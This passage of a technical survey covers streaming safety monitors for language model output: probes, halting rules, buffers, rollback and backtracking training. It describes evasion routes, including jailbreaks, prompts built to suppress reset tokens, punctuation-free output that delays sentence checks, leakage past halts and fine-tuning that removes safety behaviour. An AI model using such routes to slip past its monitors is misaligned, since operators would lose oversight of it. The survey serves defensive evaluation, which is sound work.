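They also measured how much the probe slows a running service. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a chip with the model, total output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to its own chip reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but required five chips instead of four. These slowdowns are much larger than we would expect from the operation counts, because the service holds each token back until its score arrives.

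### PGuard

*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of general safety probes for Alibaba's Qwen models, covering 29 categories of harm with a separate threshold for each. At every token, PGuard takes a weighted average of the activations of three layers. It computes new weights for each token because the clearest signs of harm are not always in the same layer.

The simplest version then judges each token separately. A second version adds moving averages with different decay rates, and a third uses a recurrent network, which updates a stored summary at every token. All three train on labelled segments of each response, and the loss is applied near the end of a segment, where there is enough text to judge. The table gives results for the versions built on Qwen3.5-9B and for two separate guard models. F1 is multiplied by 100 and averaged over eight sets of responses.

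| Monitor | F1 | WildChat responses stopped |
|---|---|---|
| PGuard, one token at a time | 79.5 | 5.4% |
| PGuard, moving averages | 83.3 | 5.2% |
| PGuard, recurrent | 86.0 | 4.7% |
| Stream Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 83.0 | 1.9% |
| Generative Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, complete text | 86.6 | 3.9% |

The recurrent version nearly matches a full-text classifier without running a second language model. But it stops almost 5% of WildChat responses, which Lin and colleagues treat as harmless, and this is more than twice the share that Stream Qwen3Guard stops. Cutting off that many ordinary answers would annoy users, so PGuard is better suited to the first stage of a cascade. When Lin and colleagues added an external model as a second stage, the share of harmless responses blocked on another dataset fell from 0.215% to 0.056%, and recall did not change.

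Of the unsafe responses PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of their tokens. Lin and colleagues did not compare when PGuard flagged a response with when the harm began, so it may have flagged some responses based on the request. The recurrent version starts each response from a summary of the request.

PGuard reduced the output of a model with 122 billion parameters by 0.8% to 2.3%. Before Lin and colleagues optimised the software, PGuard reduced output by 2.4% to 5.3% across three models. One of the most effective changes was to compute a risk score only at regular intervals, while still updating the stored summary at every token.

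Lin and colleagues' tests also cast doubt on NExT-Guard's 25-point lead over Stream Qwen3Guard on SafeRLHF. They measured an F1 of 80 for NExT-Guard on that set and 93 for Stream Qwen3Guard. They used a larger version of Stream Qwen3Guard, counted controversial text as unsafe and had to choose NExT-Guard's thresholds themselves, so which monitor scores higher evidently depends a lot on the settings.

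### ProbGuard

A model's output probabilities can also reveal a risk that a monitor reading only the text would miss. In the bleach example, the model may write "water" after giving a 24% chance to "vinegar", which would have made the sentence dangerous.

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, use these probabilities to forecast harm from the first few tokens. At each step:

1. ProbGuard takes the 50 most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.
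2. It converts each token into an embedding, the list of numbers with which a language model represents a token.
3. It averages the 50 embeddings, weighted by probability, and passes the result to a fine-tuned Qwen3 model in place of an ordinary token.

The Qwen3 model then predicts the probability that the full response will be unsafe. Its training targets are nearly the same as StreamGuard's, with 16 continuations of each opening, but here the guarded model generates the continuations.

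The tests of ProbGuard used six jailbreaks against Qwen3-8B, with 100 harmful requests from each of two collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. After ten tokens, the largest version of ProbGuard cut the average attack success rate from 53.8% to 0.8% on AdvBench and from 37.8% to 0.7% on HarmBench. Llama Guard 3, an ordinary classifier run on the same ten tokens, cut the rates to 3.7% and 1.2%.

These figures don't show whether ProbGuard is usable, because Huang and colleagues report no false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, and a monitor that stopped every response would have scored 0% on both collections. They set the threshold on a single safety dataset. They also trained ProbGuard on openings of 5 to 15 tokens and tested it on at most 20, so the results don't cover harm that begins later.

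The probabilities also seem to matter less than the training target. Huang and colleagues trained another version of ProbGuard that received only the tokens the model had written. They evaluated forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted and the estimated risk, where lower is better. For Qwen3-8B, ProbGuard scored 0.014, the text-only version 0.016, and Stream Qwen3Guard, which had not been trained on this target, 0.115. The probabilities helped somewhat more with Llama 3, where ProbGuard scored 0.023 and the text-only version 0.029.

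ProbGuard also uses much more compute than a linear probe, since it runs a second language model with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It saves compute mainly by checking only the start of a response.

### Who can use these methods

Only someone who runs the model can use a probe. Even for them, reading activations in a live service is difficult, because the software processes tokens from many users together and the mix of users can change at every step. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a tool that tracks which activations belong to which request in two widely used programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. The tool can abort a response when a probe flags it, but operators have to supply their own probes.

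A probe also works only with the model it was trained on. According to Lin and colleagues, moving PGuard to a new model requires choosing the layers again and retraining the probe, even within the same model family. ProbGuard transfers more easily. A version trained on Qwen3-8B also forecast well for Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

A customer of a closed model could use ProbGuard only if the provider returned the 50 highest probabilities at every step. If the provider returns only text, the customer could train a text-only forecaster in the same way. Huang and colleagues' figures suggest it would be only slightly less accurate.

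## Choosing the rule that stops generation

A monitor or probe gives every token a score, and a halting rule turns the scores into a decision about whether to stop generating. Even a very accurate monitor can stop too many harmless responses if a single wrong score is enough to end a response.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that a monitor raises a false alarm on one harmless token in 10,000 and that its errors are independent. A harmless response of 1,000 tokens then has a 90.5% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing without an alarm, so a service that stops at the first alarm cuts off 9.5% of such responses. Requiring two alarms anywhere in the response reduces this to about 0.5%. Requiring two in a row reduces it to about 0.001%, because each of the 999 neighbouring pairs has a 1 in 100 million chance of being two false alarms.

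Real errors cluster, however, because a monitor judges neighbouring tokens on almost the same text. The last column of this table keeps the error rate per token but assumes that each false alarm has a 50% chance of being immediately followed by another.

| Rule | 1,000 tokens, independent errors | 10,000 tokens, independent errors | 1,000 tokens, clustered errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first alarm | 9.5% | 63% | 4.9% |
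| Stop after two alarms anywhere | 0.5% | 26% | 2.5% |
| Stop after two alarms in a row | 0.001% | 0.01% | 2.5% |

When errors cluster, waiting for a second alarm only halves the number of harmless responses stopped, so an operator can't calculate a rule's false alarm rate from the error rate per token. The operator can measure it reliably only by running the rule on many complete harmless responses and counting how many it stops.

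### The rules in use

The simplest rule stops the response as soon as one score passes a threshold. *ADTGuard* (2026) gives an example in which a model offers suggestions for ridiculing people in polite-sounding language. The risk score rose as the suggestions accumulated, but it passed the threshold of 0.5 only at token 105, after the user had received four of them. The service withheld six more. A lower threshold would have stopped the response sooner but caused more false alarms elsewhere.

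Many systems use a default threshold of 0.5, but this number is arbitrary. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that two widely used models had their best F1 at a threshold of about 0.1.

Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor stops a response once k of its tokens, not necessarily consecutive, have passed the threshold. As they raised k, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Given their mix of harmful and harmless responses, this means the false alarm rate fell from roughly 15% to 1.5%, while the monitor missed 9% of harmful responses instead of 1%. They recommend keeping k below 10, partly to limit how many harmful words the user sees. The count never resets, so a long harmless response can reach k through scattered mistakes, as the 10,000-token column shows.

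Stream Qwen3Guard avoids this problem by requiring two unsafe tokens in a row. Zhao and colleagues call this rule debouncing in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, after the engineering term for ignoring a switch's brief flickers. Kavumba and colleagues use the same rule for StreamGuard.

Rules that wait for more evidence can miss very short answers. If a user asks whether it is safe to mix bleach with vinegar and the model answers "Yes", there may be only one token to judge. Lenin and colleagues point out that this weakness hardly affects F1, because few test sets contain such short harmful responses. To catch them, their HaloGuard 2.0 stops a response when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. Its multilingual version requires three tokens in a row to score at least 0.675, so it cannot stop a harmful answer of one or two tokens.

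Other rules smooth the scores before applying a threshold, as Anthropic's probe does with its moving average. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, instead keeps a running total of the evidence. *SafeDream* (2026) applies it to the turns of a conversation, but the same formula works for tokens:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

Here Λₜ is the log-odds of the risk score p, or log(p / (1 − p)), and κ is a baseline. The total G rises when Λₜ is above κ and otherwise falls back towards zero. The rule raises an alarm when G reaches a chosen level.

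Suppose κ is −3 and the alarm level is 8. A single token with a risk of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2 and adds 5.2 to the total, which is not enough for an alarm. Three tokens in a row with a risk of 0.5 have log-odds of 0 and add 3 each, so the total reaches 9 and the response stops. A threshold of 0.9 applied to each token separately would instead stop the response at the single high-risk token but not at the three moderate ones.

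SafeDream sets its baseline, κ, to the average log-odds of harmless conversations. This would be risky over thousands of tokens, because the running total would have no tendency to fall on harmless text and could drift up to the alarm level by chance. A monitor that scores every token therefore needs a baseline somewhat above the harmless average.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used a version of CUSUM, which accumulates scores across tokens, to detect when a model starts making things up. Among the cases it caught, detection took 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a simple per-token score at the same false alarm rate. The two detectors computed their scores differently, so accumulation may not explain the whole gain. Harmful content may also behave differently from invented facts.

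A more elaborate rule does not always help. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared a single threshold with statistical tests that learn which scores are normal at each step of a response. On Li and colleagues' data, with scores from the Streaming Content Monitor, the single threshold caught nearly all the harmful responses, more than any of the tests. On conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave, with scores from Llama Guard, one of the tests caught the most, but less than 80%. The single threshold raised alarms earlier on both datasets. The quality of the scores evidently mattered more than the choice of rule.

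### Checking tokens, blocks or sentences

A monitor that checks less often has fewer chances to raise a false alarm. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for checking sentences. They consider token-level monitors unstable and wasteful, especially on long reasoning, where signs of harm build up gradually. Their system works as follows:

1. It cuts the response at every comma, full stop, question mark and exclamation mark. The resulting "sentences" average only about ten tokens, so many are really clauses.
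2. While the model writes the next sentence, SentGuard, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, reads the request and the response up to the end of the last complete sentence. It writes a verdict of safe, uncertain or unsafe.
3. The service shows a sentence to the user only after SentGuard has cleared it. The main tests count "uncertain" as unsafe.

Checking a sentence takes 36 milliseconds on average. If the model paused for each check, a typical 16-sentence response would take 576 milliseconds longer. The model keeps writing during each check, so only the last one adds a delay, as long as the model writes no faster than about 160 tokens a second.

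Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful responses within their first two sentences and wrongly stopped 7.41% of harmless ones. Yu and colleagues built one of these sets, StreamSafe, and trained SentGuard on other conversations from the same collection, so the table separates StreamSafe from the four public sets.

| Monitor | Caught within two sentences, public sets | False alarms, public sets | Caught within two sentences, StreamSafe | False alarms, StreamSafe |
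|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.7% | 8.1% | 89.8% | 4.8% |
| Stream Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 77.8% | 8.5% | 36.9% | 12.6% |
| Generative Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 84.3% | 11.8% | 52.0% | 45.4% |

SentGuard clearly flags more responses early than the token-level monitor does. But the results do little to support the claim that checking every token causes frequent false alarms. On the four public sets, the token-level monitor stopped almost the same share of harmless responses as SentGuard, and on two of them it stopped fewer. Training seems to matter more than whether the monitor checks tokens or sentences. When Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard only on complete responses, the share it caught within two sentences on one public set fell from 88.7% to 61.3%.

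Checking answers one sentence at a time can also cause many false alarms. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that worked this way. It typically stopped harmful answers after 7% of their length, but at the same threshold it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones.

The sentences behind the 90.5% figure are also counted from the start of the response instead of from where the harm begins, so some early verdicts may be based on the request.

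The main objection to longer units is that they delay the halt. If harm begins at a random point in a ten-token unit, the monitor waits five or six tokens on average before it can judge the unit. With a 32-token unit, it waits about 16. A token-level monitor can react immediately, and often does. The two 8-billion-parameter monitors that Kavumba and colleagues compared halted most harmful responses by the end of the first unsafe sentence and only 2% to 3% of them after it, so waiting for the end of the sentence would not have made any of the timely halts earlier.

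Punctuation is also an unreliable guide to length. Yu and colleagues' software does not treat decimals, web addresses or computer code specially, so it would split "2.5" in two but could treat a long stretch of code as one sentence. An attacker could ask for an answer without punctuation, which would delay the first check until the end. A service that holds back unchecked text would show nothing until then, while other services would already have shown the whole answer. An operator can prevent this by setting a maximum length for each unit.

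Fixed-length blocks of tokens have a predictable maximum delay, but they can end mid-phrase. A compromise is to score every token and apply the halting rule to the average of the last ten scores. This smooths out isolated mistakes much as a ten-token block does, but a very high score can stop generation before the end of a block.

### When harmful responses are rare

When harmful responses are rare, most of the responses a rule stops can be harmless, even if it seldom stops a harmless one. Suppose that 1 response in 10,000 is harmful and that the rule has 95% recall and a false alarm rate of 0.05%, about the highest rate consistent with Anthropic's production test. Out of a million responses, the rule stops 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 16% of the 595 responses it stops are harmful.

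The table shows the share of correct halts for other rates, always with 95% recall.

| False alarm rate | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful | 1 in 100,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.7% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.05% | 66% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 0.005% | 95% | 66% | 16% |

Raising recall hardly helps. Perfect recall would raise the share in the example only from 16% to 17%. The operator has to lower the false alarm rate, and a stricter threshold that does this usually lets more harmful output through.

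A cascade can avoid much of this loss. If its second check cleared 90% of the false alarms and kept all the correct ones, the share of correct halts would rise from 16% to 66%. An operator can stop a response immediately when its score exceeds a high threshold, and send it to a slower model when the score falls between that threshold and a lower one. The uncertain cases are the most useful to send. When the guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* passed along the half of its cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the remaining text cases fell from 15.3% to 4.1%.

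*PGuard* lets the operator decide whether flagged content leads to a report, an interruption or steering, so an alarm does not have to end the response. For mild or doubtful cases, a report for later review may be enough.

### Setting thresholds for different harms and audiences

Stopping five harmless responses for each harmful one may be acceptable if the harmful one explains how to make a nerve agent, but not if it contains a mild insult. If missing a harmful response is r times as bad as stopping a harmless one, the service should stop generating when the probability of harm exceeds 1 / (1 + r). This threshold is about 1% when r is 100 and 25% when r is 3.

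This formula requires scores that are accurate probabilities, which many monitors do not provide. Operators can instead decide what share of harmless responses they are willing to stop and choose the threshold that catches the most harmful responses within that limit. *AERIC* (2026) sets its threshold this way. On its calibration data for Qwen3-8B, the monitor caught 77% of harmful responses within 16 tokens with a 5% limit and 90% with a 10% limit.

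Schirmer and colleagues describe two ways to make such a limit hold for future responses. The first, conformal calibration, which value-filtered decoding also uses, makes the limit hold on average. For a limit of 1% and 1,000 harmless calibration responses, the rule may stop at most nine of them. The second is for an operator who wants to be, say, 95% sure that the true rate is below 1%, and it allows the rule to stop only about four. A limit of 0.05% on average requires at least 1,999 harmless responses, and the rule may not stop any of them.

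The calibration responses must also resemble the service's own traffic. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of user requests from WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of real conversations. Published results can be too optimistic when thresholds are fitted to the test data. Lenin and colleagues found that choosing a separate threshold for each test set raised average F1 by about three points, an advantage that a live service with mixed traffic does not have.

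A service can give each type of harm its own threshold, as *PGuard* does for its 29 categories, but the false alarms add up. If each threshold stopped a different 0.05% of harmless responses, together they would stop 1.45%. It makes sense to allow most of these false alarms in the categories for the gravest harms and to accept more misses on mild ones.

The choice of rule also depends on the audience. Li and colleagues suggest a small k for children, because a missed harmful response is the greater worry, and a larger k for customer service, where interruptions annoy users. Stream Qwen3Guard offers a similar choice between a strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. On the English response tests, switching modes changed the F1 of the 8-billion-parameter version by at most 1.5 points. But on Chinese responses about politically sensitive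 topics, F1 fell from 90.9 in strict mode to 70.5 in loose mode, so an operator should compare the modes on its own users' topics and languages.

Changing the threshold cannot fix a monitor that works poorly in a user's language. With the same stopping rule for all languages, the multilingual monitor HaloGuard 2.0 missed 4.6% of harmful English responses and stopped 4.7% of harmless ones. In Hindi, it missed 22.2% of harmful responses and stopped 12.8% of harmless ones. A lower threshold for Hindi would catch more harmful responses but stop even more harmless ones, so Hindi speakers need a better monitor.

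## What happens to the text already written

When a monitor raises an alarm, the model has already written part of the response, and the user may have read some of it. The service can leave that text on the screen, withdraw it, replace it with a refusal, or roll back and rewrite.

Leaving the text in place is simplest, and it does no harm if the visible part is innocent. But a response that breaks off halfway looks like a technical fault. In *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, participants suspected a content filter when a response seemed to hang.

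Withdrawing text protects people from accidental exposure. Most people read about four words a second, while a model that writes 50 tokens a second produces nearly forty, so text that disappears after one second is mostly unread. Withdrawal does nothing against an attacker, who can record the stream with a program. If the text goes to another company's application, withdrawal also depends on that application acting on the signal to remove it.

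A refusal at least tells the user why the response ended, but after a false alarm the user loses the whole answer. A false alarm does less damage if the system rewrites the text instead, because the answer continues in other words. However, rewriting takes time, and the second version can be harmful too.

### How much a buffer hides

A service that holds back the newest tokens delays the first word by the buffer size divided by the generation speed. A 40-token buffer at 50 tokens a second adds 0.8 seconds. The delay does not build up over the response. Once the last check is done, the service can release the whole buffer, so the final word arrives hardly later than it would without the buffer.

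The amount of harmful text that gets out is

harmful tokens shown = max(0, detection delay − buffer size)

| Buffer | Wait for the first word | Shown if the detection delay is 30 tokens | Shown if it is 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 seconds | 30 tokens | 100 tokens |
| 40 tokens | 0.8 seconds | 0 | 60 tokens |
| 100 tokens | 2 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| a full 1,000-token response | 20 seconds | 0 | 0 |

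Detection delays vary a lot between responses, so an operator should base the buffer size on the slow detections rather than the average one.

### Text that leaks before the halt

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested how often a halt comes too late. They describe Anthropic's first system of this kind, which has one classifier for requests and another for responses. At every token, the response classifier forecasts whether the complete response will be harmful. The tested version was built to block help with chemical weapons. The test had three steps:

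1. They collected 10,000 complete outputs from jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.7% of the attempts.
2. When the response classifier had caught an attempt that the request classifier missed, they cut the response at the token where the score first passed the threshold.
3. A language model compared the remaining text with an answer from a model trained to help with any request, and judged whether the text was already harmful.

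In 117 of the 10,000 attempts (1.17%), the halt came too late, and the text the user had already seen was harmful. The share among responses halted midway must be higher, because the 10,000 attempts include those that the request classifier blocked before the user could see any response. About 330 other attempts got past both classifiers, so counting the late halts raises the number of possible failures by about a third.

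This test may understate the leakage. A halt could count as timely even if the user had read a harmful sentence, as long as the judge did not rate the fragment harmful overall. The test also assumes that the stream stops at the exact token that triggers the alarm.

A real service may keep sending text after its classifier flags a response. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack an earlier prototype, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a field. The classifier had correctly flagged the response, but a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 500 characters. Microsoft's asynchronous filter can let through about twice as much before its signal arrives.

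### Rolling back and trying again

With a buffer, a service can delete a harmful passage that the user has not seen and continue from the text before it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, describe such a system:

1. The service holds back the newest 40 tokens.
2. After every 20 tokens, a monitor reads the request and the whole response so far.
3. If the monitor judges the text unsafe, the service deletes the 40 hidden tokens and returns the model to its internal state before them.
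4. The model receives the request and its own deleted answer, with an instruction to criticise itself briefly, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized".
5. This self-criticism fills the buffer, and the response continues from there. If the monitor objects again, the service makes another attempt, up to a limit of five.

Because the buffer is twice as long as the interval between checks, the monitor checks every harmful passage at least twice before any of it reaches the user. If the monitor flags the passage only at a later check, the user has already seen the beginning, and the rollback does not remove it.

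Rollback lets a system use strong steering only where it is needed. Hu and colleagues tried contrastive decoding, which subtracts the scores of an unsafe model much as SafeInfer does, on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Without intervention, 12.3% of the model's responses were harmful. Quality in the table is how often a judge preferred the model's response to GPT-4o's.

| Method | Harmful responses | Quality |
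|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.6% | about 0 |
| Contrastive decoding only after a rollback | 4.6% | 49.6 |
| Self-criticism after a rollback | 4.5% | 56.0 |

Steering every token at full strength ruined the responses. Applying the same steering only after a rollback was safer and preserved most of the quality, because harmless responses passed through unchanged.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests the same system with Stream Qwen3Guard as the monitor and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, generating the text. The buffer was again 40 tokens, and the system allowed up to five retries. Most of the prompts were jailbreak attempts, and two other models rated the safety of the responses.

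| Mode of Qwen3-4B | Safe, first judge | Safe, second judge | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 47.5% before, 85.7% after | 64.7% before, 95.7% after | 70 tokens |
| Reasons before answering | 43.8% before, 72.0% after | 59.0% before, 88.9% after | 101 tokens |

At 50 tokens a second, a wait of 70 tokens lasts 1.4 seconds. Hu and colleagues' measure includes the 40 tokens that fill the buffer at the start, so rollbacks account for only 30 of the 70, or about three rollbacks for every four responses. Ordinary traffic would trigger far fewer.

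The responses' quality scores also rose, from 50.0 to 66.4 in the direct mode, probably because the judge prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. We can therefore infer little from the increase about the quality of answers to ordinary questions.

Zhao and colleagues also retrained Qwen3-4B to be safer, with rewards for safe and helpful answers. When the retrained model answered directly, the first judge rated it safe in 86.5% of cases, hardly better than rollback, so rollback is a good substitute for retraining in this mode. It is a poor substitute when the model uses reasoning, where the same judge rated rollback safe in 72.0% of cases and the retrained model in 83.4%.

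Retries also give harmful text more chances to get past the monitor. Suppose that a jailbreak makes every attempt harmful and that the monitor independently misses 10% of harmful passages. A service that halts at the first alarm lets 10% of these passages through. If the service allows five retries, the model gets six attempts, and the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Rewriting helps only if the intervention changes what the model writes. An operator should also halt the response if the last retry fails, because otherwise the user would see text that the monitor has just rejected.

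### Redirecting the model without deleting its text

*Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) presents SafeNudge, which leaves almost all of the text in place. A probe checks each token. When it detects harm, the system replaces the current token with a hidden message in which the model apologises and promises a very safe response. The system then adds a copy of the last few visible tokens after the message, so that the sentence continues smoothly for the user. It intervenes at most once per response.

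Fonseca and colleagues forced Llama 3.1 8B to begin its answers to 260 harmful requests with a phrase such as "Sure, here is a". The safety control they tested reduced the share of unsafe answers from 55.4% to 25.0% and increased the time per token by about a third. With a version of the model stripped of its safety training, the share fell only from 82.7% to 72.3%.

The probe had caught 97% of unsafe responses in a separate test, so many of the remaining failures probably came from the hidden message, which seems to work mainly by reactivating safety training the model already has. Self-criticism after a rollback may also be limited by its reliance on that training.

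### Models trained to retract their own text

A model can also learn to retract text without a monitor. Suppose it has written "Open a window. Then mix the bleach with vinegar". The table shows three ways to correct this, with each word counted as one token.

| Method | What the model writes next | What the user should see |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | a reset token and a new response | Sorry, I can't help with that. |
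| Targeted replacement | a backtrack token, the harmful words again, a replace token and a safe version | Open a window. Then rinse the sink with water. |
| Backtracking by a number | a token for the type of harm, a token meaning "delete the last five" and a safe continuation | Open a window. Then rinse the sink with water. |

The reset token is the oldest of the three. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, first trained models on unsafe openings followed by a reset and a safe response. They then used pairs of responses to train the models to prefer the one with a reset when the opening was unsafe and the one without when it was safe. This second stage mattered most, since models seldom used the token after the first. Compared with models given the same training without resets, the share of unsafe responses to 1,033 harmful prompts fell from 5.2%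 to 1.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 10.8% to 6.1% for the smaller Gemma 2 2B.

The improvement also held when a user tried repeatedly. With ten random responses to each prompt, the ordinary Llama model gave at least one unsafe response to 66% of the prompts, and the model with resets did so for 16%.

The Llama model reset about half of its responses to these prompts. Most of these resets were probably unnecessary, because the ordinary version gave unsafe responses in only 5.2% of cases. On average, users waited an extra second for the first word of the final response. Lowering the reset token's logit by 5 removed most of this delay with little loss of safety, but lowering it by 20 doubled the share of unsafe responses. The models almost never reset on ordinary tasks.

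A reset discards the whole response, so a streaming service has to hold it all back or be ready to withdraw it. Resetting is also wasteful when one bad sentence appears on the third page.

*BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced targeted replacement for harmful passages that interrupt ordinary text. The researchers had a model generate 128,000 training questions and answers containing such passages, each with a safe replacement. They then tested the trained models on 100 answers that began normally and already contained the start of a harmful passage. Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases with ordinary training, 45% with a reset method and 9% with BSAFE. The test answers closely resembled the training data, which favours BSAFE.

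BSAFE training hardly changed the models' scores on two mathematics tests, but a follow-up by some of the same researchers found that it had made ordinary answers worse. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) report that a judge preferred the BSAFE model's answers to a standard model's in only 28.2% of comparisons. They attribute this to the generic, low-quality answers in the training data. When they instead built the data by inserting harmful passages into the model's own good answers, the figure rose to 49.4%.

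The model also no longer repeats the harmful words. It writes only how many tokens to delete, and software outside the model removes them from the stream. This saved an average of 73 tokens per correction, or about three seconds at typical speeds.

After supervised training on these examples, reinforcement learning teaches the model to correct its own mistakes. A second model reads each response and assigns a reward:

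| What happened | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe response without a retraction | +1 |
| Harmful response without a retraction | −1 |
| Harmful text retracted, safe and useful continuation | +1 |
| Harmful text retracted, poor or harmful continuation | −0.2 |
| Harmless text retracted | −0.5 |

With these rewards, if corrections always succeed, retracting has a higher average reward than continuing whenever the text is more than 43% likely to be harmful. At 43%, both average about 0.14.

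The next table gives attack success rates across several Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. In the last column, the attack placed harmful text in the middle of the answer.

| Training | Plain harmful requests | Harmful text inserted midway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% to 28% | 68% to 81% |
| Supervised backtracking | 14% to 17% | 3% to 6% |
| Supervised backtracking and reinforcement learning | 1% to 2% | 3% to 7% |

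Supervised training was enough to make the models recover from inserted text. Reinforcement learning mainly helped with plain requests. Sel and colleagues suggest that it also makes models less likely to start writing harmful text, but their test gives this only modest support. When they prevented one model from writing the backtracking tokens, its attack success rate rose from 1% to 18%, close to the standard version's 24%. Most of the improvement therefore came from retractions, and a service without a buffer would have shown users the harmful text before the model retracted it. The buffer must be at least as long as the longest deletion. If the model deletes 60 tokens and the buffer holds 40, the user has already received 20 of them.

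### Self-correction compared with an outside halt

Self-correction needs no second model at run time, but it relies on the same network that a jailbreak has just caused to write harmful text. Zhang and colleagues tested their Llama model against AutoDAN, an automated search that refines handwritten jailbreaks. The model reset 84.5% of its responses, yet the attack succeeded in 37% of cases. Even if every response without a reset was harmful, in at least 21.5% of cases the model retracted its text and then wrote something harmful again, with the jailbreak still in the prompt.

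As a simple remedy, Zhang and colleagues mention showing a stock refusal whenever the model resets. This turns the reset into a halt and would have limited AutoDAN's success to 15.5% at most. But whenever the model reset unnecessarily, the user would get a refusal instead of an answer.

Attacks aimed at the retraction itself have improved little on ordinary attacks. Zhang and colleagues optimised prompts both to produce harmful text and to suppress the reset token. These prompts succeeded in 21% of cases, compared with 16.5% for the ordinary attack. Sel, Keshava and colleagues found no change under a similar attack on their model. In both cases the attacker could act only through the prompt. Anyone who controls decoding can forbid the backtracking tokens, so a service that lets customers adjust token probabilities should exclude these tokens from the adjustment.

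Fine-tuning is a more serious threat. Sel, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a BSAFE model on 100 harmful examples, using a method that protects only the first few tokens of a response. The success rate of attacks that supply the start of the answer rose from 5.7% to 80.3%. With a method that preserves the model's use of backtracking tokens, the rate rose only to 7.7%. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can enforce the second method, but someone who downloads the model will not use it.

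An outside halt has weaknesses too, since monitors miss some harmful text and software can let extra tokens through. But once the halt takes effect, nothing the model would have written next can reach the user, and fine-tuning the model does not alter a separate monitor. Self-correction is therefore better as an addition to an outside halt than as a replacement. The operator then has to give the model time to correct itself, because a monitor that halts at the first harmful token ends the response before the retraction. One solution is to have the monitor decide whether to halt only when text is about to leave the buffer.

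### What commercial services send to the application

Commercial services mostly stop the response and leave the application to handle the text already written. Anthropic has used streaming classifiers this way since its Claude 4 models. The example in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows that an application can receive part of a response before the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic also sends a category, such as cyber, and a short explanation. Earlier, it sent only the stop reason and told developers to write their own message for the user.

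The application must then remove or rephrase the refused turn. Anthropic warns that continuing with the same history will lead to further refusals. Its sample code clears the whole conversation, which is safe, but a user could lose an hour of harmless work after a false alarm. Anthropic also charges for the tokens written before the halt. An application that looks only for this stop reason will miss other refusals, because a request that fails validation returns an error and a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text.

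When Microsoft's buffered mode blocks text, the application receives a content filtering error. Microsoft now lets any customer switch on its asynchronous mode, which it once limited to approved customers. AWS describes its buffered mode as the more accurate of its two modes. OpenAI's moderation scores arrive too late to stop a stream, so an application that streams text and then acts on the scores has to withdraw text it has already sent.

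An application can remove text from a user's screen, but it often cannot undo an agent's completed actions. If a halt arrives while the model is still writing a tool call, the application should discard the unfinished call. If the call is complete and the email has gone out, a rollback cannot unsend it. An application can stream an agent's prose to the user while holding every tool call until the whole call has passed its checks.

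## Testing the controls and finding where they fail

A test of a safety control should measure which responses it stops, how early it stops them, and what problems it causes for users who ask for nothing harmful. Published scores often cover only the first.

### A test procedure

1. Write down what counts as harmful. Lenin and colleagues treat a rude answer as safe if it gives no practical help with causing harm, while the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists insults among its categories of harm. Stopping such an answer is correct under one policy and a false alarm under the other.
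2. Collect harmful, borderline and harmless responses. Many of the harmful ones should begin harmlessly, with a mark where the harm starts. Borderline responses treat dangerous topics legitimately, such as advice to a nurse about overdose thresholds. Most of the harmless ones should come from the service's own traffic.
3. Run the whole system as users will meet it, with its buffer, its halting rule and a normal load. Many researchers replay stored responses instead, as in *ADTGuard*, but a replay cannot reveal a server that keeps sending text after a halt, as one of Anthropic's prototypes did.
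4. Measure recall, the false alarm rate and the detection delay, and report them separately for each topic and language.
5. Ask the same harmless questions with the control on and off. Compare the wait for the first word, the generation speed and the quality of the answers, using judges who don't know which answers came from which system.
6. Pay people to defeat the system, and repeat the test after every change.

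For the second step, Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) offers a useful model. Its test set, SingStreamBench, combines requests and responses in six ways:

| Request | Response | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
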